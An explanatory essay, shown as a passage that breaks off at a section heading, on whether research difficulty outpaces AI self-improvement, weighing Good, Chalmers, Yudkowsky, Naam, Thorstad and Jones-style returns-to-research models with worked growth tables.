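# Do problems get harder faster than AI improves, and how far can growth in AI problem-solving be projected?

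## What does it mean for problems to get harder faster than AI improves?

Designing an artificial intelligence (AI) system is itself a problem, so a system that solves problems well enough could help design its own successor. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

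One can accept Good's definition without accepting his conclusion. The people who built the machine will already have made the easier improvements, so the next ones will be harder to find. If the difficulty increases by more than the machine's ability does, each improvement will be smaller or slower than the last, and there will be no intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) places the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who argue from diminishing returns or fundamental limits, in contrast to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think an explosion is possible.

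The philosopher David Chalmers identifies the step in Good's argument on which the two sides disagree. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) reconstructs the argument as follows. The first machine more intelligent than its makers can build a machine more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin. That machine can do likewise, and after enough rounds the machines are far more intelligent than humans. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 rounds. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, as Chalmers's imagined opponent proposes, the total gain levels off at about 21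 per cent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He still leans towards proportionality, because only a modest difference in design ability separated Turing, who invented the computer, from an average person, who invented nothing of importance.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the same dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI system gets from reinvesting an improvement. He borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. (Chalmers's shrinking series, in which each gain brings half as large a gain, has a k of one half.) Yudkowsky described an "intelligence fizzle" with k below 1, a steady "combustion" with k slightly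 above 1, much like the growth of the world economy, and an explosion with k far above 1. He meant the uranium pile as an illustration, not an argument by analogy. Physicists can calculate k for uranium, but nobody can yet calculate it for minds.

### Three yardsticks for difficulty

Comparing how much harder problems get with how much AI improves means little until each is measured in some unit. Researchers use at least three such units.

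The easiest measure of difficulty to grasp is the number of hours a skilled person needs to solve a problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in its "time horizon". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with 50 per cent probability. Difficulty and capability can then both be measured in hours. But hours measure how hard a problem is for people, which can differ from how hard it is for computers. A person needs many minutes to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which a computer can do almost instantly. People recognise a friend's face in less than a second, but computer scientists needed decades to write programs that do it reliably. Researchers also cannot time people on a problem that no person has solved.

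Measuring difficulty by computation gives a different ordering. By this measure, a problem's difficulty is the number of elementary steps a program needs to solve it. If a program opens a combination lock by trying every code, each extra digit multiplies the number of codes by ten, so a computer ten times as fast can handle exactly one more digit in the same time. Yudkowsky's fizzle case relies on this measure, arguing that for most interesting tasks, computing power must grow exponentially to produce a linear gain in performance. However, the number of steps also depends on the method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result gives the same sum in two operations. Better methods like this raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a program needs less computation to reach a fixed level of performance.

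Another measure is research effort, the work of finding the next improvement, whether people or AI systems do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why effort yields less and less. "Fishing out" means that the more progress a field has made, the more effort it needs to keep up the same rate of progress. "Stepping on toes" means that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. Tadepalli gives examples of fishing out in AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, so they can't make those discoveries again.

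The lock example shows how much measures of difficulty can differ. Writing a program that tries every code takes a few minutes of research effort, but running it on a long enough code would take longer than the age of the universe.

Of the three, research effort comes closest to Good's argument, because his machines do research. An old argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Chalmers retells, illustrates the connection. In it, human-level AI systems design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, so the problems never get harder.

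Suppose each doubling makes AI designers twice as fast, and the first takes two years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling will still take two years. If it takes three times as much work, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows. If it takes one and a half times as much, the doublings come faster and faster, and the whole series fits within eight years. Neither rising difficulty nor rising speed is enough to settle whether Good was right, because the outcome depends on which grows faster.

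### Solving problems faster and solving new ones

Solomonoff's designers get faster without becoming more intelligent. For this reason, Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent. He says a "speed explosion" could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse, though he thinks the two would work well together.

Tadepalli makes a similar distinction between efficiency and capability in current AI research. In his model, efficiency is the research output per unit of computation on tasks that AI already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Many economic models of research leave out this distinction and add all researchers into one total. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.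 He reasonably finds this implausible. If an AI system cannot find the key idea, running a thousand copies of it may not help.

Progress in AI's efficiency does not make up for a lack of progress in its capability, or vice versa. Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours and AI can take over 90 of them. However fast the AI becomes, the person still has ten hours of work, so the project speeds up at most tenfold. If AI instead learns to do every task, but the stock of computers stays fixed and the programs need as much computing power to run as before, the same computing power has to stretch over more work. Tadepalli concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration from software needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, a condition that takes some mathematics to state exactly.

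Descriptions of the feedback loop often don't distinguish between AI becoming more capable and AI becoming more efficient. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get "better and faster", and the larger workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it further. The philosopher Toby Ord separates the two in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He observes that several recent models measure only efficiency, and so describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", which he regards as something like a lower bound on what might happen. He allows that the distinction isn't sharp, since a system with unlimited computation would solve many problems it can't solve now. It might still do badly where there is no clean, automatic way to score the answers.

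### The shapes of growth

People who expect an explosion and people who expect a fizzle also disagree about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same proportion every year, so its doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the proportional rate rises without limit, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential.

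Hyperbolic growth is a type of super-exponential growth with the form C/(T − t)^q, where t is time and C, T and q are positive constants. The curve becomes vertical as t approaches T, a date mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An S-curve looks exponential at first, but its yearly gains begin to shrink at an inflection point, and it then levels off at a ceiling.

The table starts one curve of each shape at the value 1, with an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

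| Shape | Formula (t in years) | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| S-curve with ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.52 | 7.57 |
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 20.1 |
| Super-exponential, never infinite | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.57 | 194 million |
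| Hyperbolic | 10/(10 − t) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite | no value |

After two years the highest and lowest values differ by about 4 per cent, so a measurement with an error of 5 per cent could not distinguish a straight line from a hyperbola. The S-curve is even harder to distinguish from the exponential, because it reaches its inflection point only around year 20 and is still only 7 per cent below the exponential in year 10. The hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Solomonoff's chip designers achieve the same halving of the doubling time.

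Discussions of explosive growth often skip the fourth row. Ord stresses that a quantity can outgrow every exponential and still be finite on every date. For example, a quantity that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after never becomes infinite if the pattern continues, so accelerating growth isn't necessarily hyperbolic.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbola may describe a long climb well and then stop fitting as the quantity nears some limit, just as an exponential often turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. Some infinities are also harmless results of how performance is measured. For example, a machine that never fails has an infinite average time between failures, but its percentage of correct answers is only 100.

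The shape of growth depends on the choice of measure in less extreme cases too. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer one description to the other. Chalmers had already conceded that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. However, taking a logarithm cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. A claim of hyperbolic growth therefore depends less on the choice of measure than a claim of exponential growth does, but it requires far stronger evidence.

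With the terms defined, two questions remain. The first is whether the work required for the next improvement in AI grows faster than the ability of AI systems to do that work. The second is how far anyone can project a trend beyond the last measurement, since curves that nearly coincide for the first two years can reach 4, reach 194 million or have no value by year 30.

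## Why might solving harder problems outpace growing intelligence?

Suppose AI systems improve one level at a time, each level takes x times as much research work as the one before, and each new system works y times as fast as the system that built it. Each level then takes x/y times as long to reach as the one before. The table shows three cases, in each of which the first level takes 12 months.

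| x/y | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Time for ten levels | Time for every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | endless |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 15 months | 18.75 months | 23.4 months | 33 years | endless |

At a ratio of 0.5, infinitely many levels fit into two years, as in Solomonoff's series. At a ratio of 1, the systems gain one level a year, and because each level multiplies their speed by y, their speed grows exponentially. At 1.25, problems get harder faster than intelligence grows, so each level takes longer to reach than the last, but progress never stops. If y is 2, the systems are 32 times as fast after ten years, compared with 1,024 times as fast at a ratio of 1.

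Almost everyone in this debate accepts that problems get harder, meaning that x is above 1. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic has to show that x is above y. Several of the best-known sceptical arguments show only that x is above 1.

### Exponentially hard problems

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, expects no intelligence explosion because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, but chemists still can't solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes molecules exactly, for more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, and even the fastest of these need computation that grows with the square of the system's size.

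Naam argues that if designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could design an AI only 19 per cent more intelligent than itself, and no AI in the series would be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

One can reproduce these figures by setting the team's intelligence at 1 and assuming that designing a mind of intelligence I from scratch takes I² units of work. The team does four units of work and builds a mind of intelligence 2. That mind works twice as fast, so in the same time it does eight units and builds a mind of intelligence 2.83, the square root of 8. The next two minds reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4.

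The ceiling exists because each mind gets only as much time as the original team had. A mind of intelligence 4 that worked for twice as long would build one of 5.66. If each mind also built on its predecessor's work instead of starting again, every doubling of intelligence would take four times as much work as the last, done at twice the speed. The ratio x/y would be 2, and intelligence would grow linearly. The ceiling would disappear, but Naam's main conclusion that there is no explosion would still hold, provided that difficulty grows at least as fast as the square law says.

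In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern spells out the reasoning that Naam's argument needs. It assumes that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, which computer scientists define by how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The argument also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that these have small long-term consequences. Gwern grants that the conclusion follows, but he considers every one of these premises questionable or false. He also objects to Naam's original post, in which the new AI is only 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer, because the designer could simply copy itself.

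Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. No known fast method always solves the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. But Gwern points out that people have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does well once someone puts markings on the floor. Naam's follow-up post lists protein folding among the problems that can be exponentially hard, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It avoided simulating every atom by learning from known structures.

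Gwern adds that two agents can face the same scaling law and still differ enormously, because complexity classes ignore constant factors such as hardware speed. This reply is strong against the square law but weak against truly exponential difficulty. With a million times more computation, an agent can handle an N² problem a thousand times larger, but if the required computation doubles with each added element, it can handle only about 20 more elements.

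No theorem establishes which law applies to AI research. Computer scientists have not proved that the travelling salesman problem needs exponential time, since that depends on the unsolved question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve). Even a proof wouldn't settle the matter, because such a limit would plausibly bind human brains as much as computers, and machines would need only better rules of thumb than people have, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in a passage quoted by Gwern. More basically, nobody has stated "design a better AI" as a formal problem with a size N and a correct answer, so complexity theory cannot supply a value for x.

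Gwern also rejects the idea that an intelligence explosion must continue without limit. He emphasizes that improvement could end well above the human level, and in Naam's own example it ends at four times the intelligence of the entire team. This is a fair point about how much AI could change the world, but it doesn't settle whether problems get harder faster than AI improves. An AI could become far more intelligent than people even if each step took longer than the last.

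### Chess and logarithmic returns

The computer scientist Edward Felten compared machine design with computer chess in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than thirty years, the best chess programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. If machine design works the same way, multiplying a machine's intelligence only adds to its skill as a designer. If intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will have grown roughly as T log T after a time T, which Felten calls barely more than linear. Between T = 10 and T = 1,000, that is a 300-fold increase, compared with 100-fold for a straight line.

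In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains on the usual measures of performance. Thorstad invites anyone who doubts these measures to propose others that show exponential improvement.

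Gwern uses chess to show that a modest gap in Elo rating can mean a large advantage, because the scale is logarithmic. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo had reached 3358 by 2016. The formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 per cent in each game, which compounds to winning about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reason to think even slightly superhuman AI would matter, but it doesn't answer Felten, because winning more matches doesn't make the next chess program any easier to design.

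A more serious problem is that Felten's equation assumes a given amount of design skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence each year. For decades, chip designers instead raised performance by a roughly fixed percentage each year. If AI designers did the same, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to I log I, where I is its current level. That is faster than exponential growth, though it never becomes infinite. The logarithm Felten takes from chess is therefore compatible with both near-linear and super-exponential growth, depending on whether design skill adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, which the chess record doesn't test.

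Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines resembles playing chess, though he concedes that nobody can know for sure. He regards this as a question for complexity theory, but it seems more empirical, since the answer depends on how much each generation of AI systems contributes to the next.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a different argument about scientific understanding. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, the date the futurist Ray Kurzweil had given for the singularity, because science would have to accelerate massively.

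Allen and Greaves expected science to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's neural structure is "getting harder as we learn more," because each closer look reveals more variation. They called this the complexity brake. Even a complete wiring diagram of the brain wouldn't remove the difficulty. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compare such a diagram to one of a bird's anatomy, which isn't enough to simulate flight unless one also knows how the parts work together.

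Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Naam's discussion of brain simulation shows the weakness of this reply. He describes an IBM simulation of about 1.6 billion neurons, roughly the size of a cat's brain, that ran 600 times slower than real time. It left out the glial cells, which outnumber neurons and contribute to thought, and the electric fields through which neurons affect neighbours they are not connected to. These omissions may not matter, but someone copying a brain without understanding it cannot know in advance which details are safe to leave out.

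AI developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without copying the brain or having a detailed theory of how people do these things. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience accurately, but it slows AI only if further progress requires that kind of understanding, which it mostly hasn't so far.

### From harder research to slower progress

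Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the assumptions about growth but accepts, among other things, the idea of general intelligence and the possibility that AI will approach the human level. He considers an explosion an extraordinary claim because its advocates typically imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Thorstad therefore asks for strong evidence that growth will be fast and will stay fast over that range.

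Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of demand. Negating any argument for an explosion gives an argument for some other outcome, and he thinks the alternatives would be even harder to defend in the same detail. Both men have a point. Where the burden of proof lies affects how confident one should be before looking at the evidence, but it doesn't show whether x is above y.

Thorstad's more direct argument is that good ideas run out. Replacing human researchers with AI won't prevent this, he says, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". His example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to an economic review he cites, sustaining that pace from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

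This example supports Thorstad's case less than it seems to. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those years, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before, which puts x at about 1.14. Naam cites the chipmaker Intel as evidence that self-improvement doesn't lead to runaway growth, since Intel used its own chips to design better ones and the doubling time stayed roughly constant. But Intel's engineers did not think faster with each generation of chips. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if researchers ran on the chips they were designing. With y at 2 and x at 1.14, each doubling would then take only 57 per cent as long as the last, so progress would accelerate even though ideas were getting harder to find.

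Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because it affects y. A better chip doesn't speed up building a factory or mining the materials for it. Suppose nine tenths of the work speeds up with each doubling and one tenth doesn't speed up at all. With x still at 1.14, the doublings get shorter until the sixth, which takes about a quarter as long as the first. After that they get longer, because faster thinking saves less and less time while the difficulty keeps rising, so the acceleration is temporary. Physical limits also slow progress, and Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. How large the acceleration would be depends on the share of the work that can't be sped up, which researchers can measure but can't deduce from first principles.

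In the working-paper version, Thorstad (2022) also examines the model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast an AI system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort kept doubling the capacity of computers. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. This correction alone doesn't establish the sceptic's case, since effort rose by only 14 per cent each time capacity doubled.

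Thorstad's other objection to Bostrom is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in hardware. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's researchers running on their own chips, because their speed is only part of their ability, and how large a part again has to be measured.

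### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky draws his evidence from human evolution, while sceptics draw theirs from chess programs and chip factories. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and hominid brains grew at a steady or somewhat increasing rate throughout. If better brains had become steeply harder to find, he argues, the fossil record should show progress slowing down, and chimpanzees should have come close to catching up while our ancestors were stuck on the hard steps.

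Evolution did this with very crude methods. By a standard formula that Yudkowsky uses, a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and doing so takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Yudkowsky argues that if such a blind process made steady gains, a designer that became better at designing with each gain should accelerate. He takes the fossil record as evidence that x is close to 1, and argues that self-improvement raises y above 1.

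Even if our ancestors' intelligence grew steadily, each improvement may have required more selection than the last, since selection for intelligence probably became stronger as they came to compete more with their brains. Yudkowsky accepts this but still thinks sharply diminishing returns are unlikely, because a mutation that brought only a tiny benefit would probably never have spread. Small gains in intelligence could have kept spreading only if they brought unusually large reproductive advantages, for instance because everyone preferred the cleverest mates.

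Gwern sees diminishing returns in the same history because he counts neurons instead of generations. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat, yet a cat doesn't seem 11 times as clever as a mouse. Both views can be right, because each added neuron may contribute less intelligence while natural selection keeps improving how neurons are connected. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, not larger brains.

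A harder objection is that what was difficult for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. Engineers make wheels easily, but evolution has produced freely rotating ones only a handful of times. Yudkowsky argues that foresight should make every stage easier for engineers than it was for evolution, but he admits that this doesn't determine the shape of their difficulty curve. Engineers might take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, even though evolution covered the second stage much faster than everything before it. He would be astonished by this, because it requires a particular irregularity in the curve for which he sees no evidence, and because humans share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees.

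Yudkowsky's confidence depends on engineers following something like evolution's route, and they haven't. Computers beat people at chess long before they could hold a conversation, and Yudkowsky notes that chess programs work in a way that doesn't carry over to other human abilities. When progress comes in such a different order, irregularities in the difficulty curve seem much less surprising. The fossil record also ends at the human level, whereas the argument about an intelligence explosion mainly concerns what lies beyond it. Yudkowsky is right that there is no known reason for the curve to turn sharply upward just there, but nothing known guarantees that it stays flat. The evolutionary evidence makes a sharp rise in difficulty just above the human level less likely, but it doesn't provide a value for x in AI research.

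Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving mind will either stall or break through into rapid growth, with little in between. *Why AI may not foom* presents an alternative in which intelligence grows smoothly, at an exponential rate or slower. An AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined would make progress at the same rate they do, and would need decades to double its intelligence. This is possible, since a ratio of 1.25 gives this kind of long, slowing growth. But a slow first doubling doesn't by itself imply that later ones will be slow. If the first took twenty years and each later one took half as long as the last, the whole series would still finish within forty years.

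### How proportional must the gains be?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis rules out diminishing returns. Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing with an average person, and Thorstad criticises this comparison on two grounds. First, it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, the first because one example can't show that a relationship always holds.

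But an explosion doesn't require it to always hold. Chalmers's imagined opponent halved the gain every time, a very steep decline. If the first gain is again 10 per cent but each later gain is only 5 per cent smaller than the one before (9.5 per cent, then about 9), intelligence levels off at about seven times its starting point. If each is 2 per cent smaller, the limit is about 130 times, and if each is 1 per cent smaller, about 17,000 times.

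Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns have a very large effect over many cycles. The figures support this, since growth levels off in every series. But how far growth goes depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. The total increase is sevenfold if each generation's gain shrinks by 5 per cent, but 130-fold if it shrinks by 2 per cent. Nobody can derive that rate from complexity theory, chess ratings or fossils. Researchers would have to estimate it, and the time each generation takes, from successive generations of AI systems.

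## When does self-improvement outrun rising difficulty?

The ratio x/y separates feedback loops that accelerate from those that slow down, but researchers cannot observe it directly. They need an equation that connects research effort to progress. Most recent work borrows one from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

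dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β represent stepping on toes and fishing out, the two reasons research effort yields less and less.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate some of each other's work.

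Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, which makes the effect of β (beta) easier to see. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes them 41 per cent longer than the last. A fixed number of researchers cannot keep technology growing exponentially if β is above zero, however small it is.

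Technology did grow exponentially, which Jones attributed to exponential growth in population. If the number of researchers rises by n per cent a year, growth in technology settles at about λ/β times n per cent, the rate at which the extra researchers offset the rising difficulty. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, 10 per cent annual growth in the number of researchers leads to 12 per cent annual growth in technology.

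The fraction λ/β is the returns to research, r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, defines r for software as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This equals λ/β only while research effort grows exponentially. If the number of researchers stays constant, they don't increasingly get in each other's way, so a doubling of their cumulative work eventually brings 1/β doublings of software, which is 2 instead of 1.2 in the example. Researchers have almost always measured r while research effort was growing fast, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns away from steady growth as future work.

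### AI as the researcher

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computers, C, is fixed. Let A measure how much research labour a unit of computing power supplies. The total amount of labour is then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

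Since δ and C don't change, they combine into a single constant k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where the feedback exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Software improves exponentially if p is 1, more slowly than any exponential if p is below 1, and hyperbolically if p is above 1.

For p to be above 1, λ must be larger than β. Dividing both by β gives λ/β > 1, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β (x in the earlier terms) and the researchers' effective speed by 2^λ (y). If λ is larger than β, y is larger than x and progress accelerates.

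Researchers can therefore estimate r from human research and then work out what the same r would imply once AI does the work. They have to assume that research done by AI faces the same duplication and rising difficulty, and that doubling the number of AI researchers is as useful as doubling the number of human researchers.

### Just above and just below the threshold

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the curve becomes vertical after about seven and a half years.

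If β is 0.72 instead, r is 0.83 and p is 0.88. Each doubling takes 1.087 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops. The table shows how far software has improved in each case, with time measured in units of the first doubling.

| Time | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.72 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 59 | 32 | 20 |
| 10 | about 65,000 | 1,024 | 182 |
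| 14 | about 1.1 trillion | 16,384 | 753 |
| 15 | no value | 32,768 | 1,038 |

With r at 1.2, software has to improve about a thousandfold before its doubling time halves. Someone who timed only the first two doublings would have to detect a 7 per cent difference between them to notice the acceleration. With r at 0.83, software still improves about a thousandfold in the time the r = 1.2 curve takes to become vertical, so self-improvement can transform AI even if it is slowing down.

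Forethought makes a similar point with an example in which software's first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Leaving out stepping on toes, as these figures do, is the same as setting λ to 1.

The choice of λ greatly affects the pace, because r determines only whether progress speeds up. If r is 1.2, all the doublings together take about 9 times as long as the first when λ is 1, 15 times as long when λ is 0.6, and 29 times as long when λ is 0.3. Even an exact estimate of r is therefore not enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

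More hardware doesn't move the threshold either. Doubling C speeds up every doubling of software by the same factor, so a loop that was slowing down starts faster but still slows down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by following a single small improvement around the loop. Its "reproduction number" is the extra research productivity from that improvement divided by the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder to find. If the number is above 1, the improvement's effect grows from one development cycle to the next. Writing Jones's equation in terms of the logarithm of A, with AI as the researcher, gives a reproduction number of λ/β, which equals r.

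Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress alone does not show whether there is a self-amplifying loop. A company with a reproduction number of 0.8 could progress quickly because it has many researchers and computers, while one with a reproduction number of 1.1 could still progress slowly.

He also extends the model to several companies. For example, two AI developers might each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from the other's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

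### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Under the equation L = CA, more AI researchers can make up for any ability they lack. Forethought converts new abilities into an equivalent gain in efficiency. Tadepalli models efficiency and capability separately and gives the exact condition under which both improve fast enough.

The earlier project, in which AI took over 90 of 100 hours, could speed up at most tenfold if extra work on the automated tasks can't replace any of the work in the 10 hours left to humans. If it can replace some of that work, the ceiling on research output is higher. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when replacement is impossible and rises as it gets easier. In Tadepalli's formula, the ceiling is 10^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers would produce alone, which is tenfold at σ = 0 and a hundredfold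 at σ = 0.5.

A self-sustaining acceleration requires this ceiling to rise quickly enough as AI improves. Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and that AI output per unit of computing power grows in proportion to A^η. He then obtains two returns to research:

- for efficiency, λη/β
- for capability, λμ/((1−σ)β)

Both returns have to be above 1, because the smaller one eventually determines whether progress speeds up. When η = 1, the efficiency return equals r in the simpler model. In the explosive example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) with σ = 0.5, the capability condition requires μ to be above 0.42, so each doubling of A must remove at least a quarter of the tasks that still need people. If σ = 0, it must remove at least 44 per cent of them.

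In this model, an explosion can occur even though AI never automates all research, as long as the share left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough. That is a strong assumption, since the last few tasks may remain because they are unusually hard to automate.

### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

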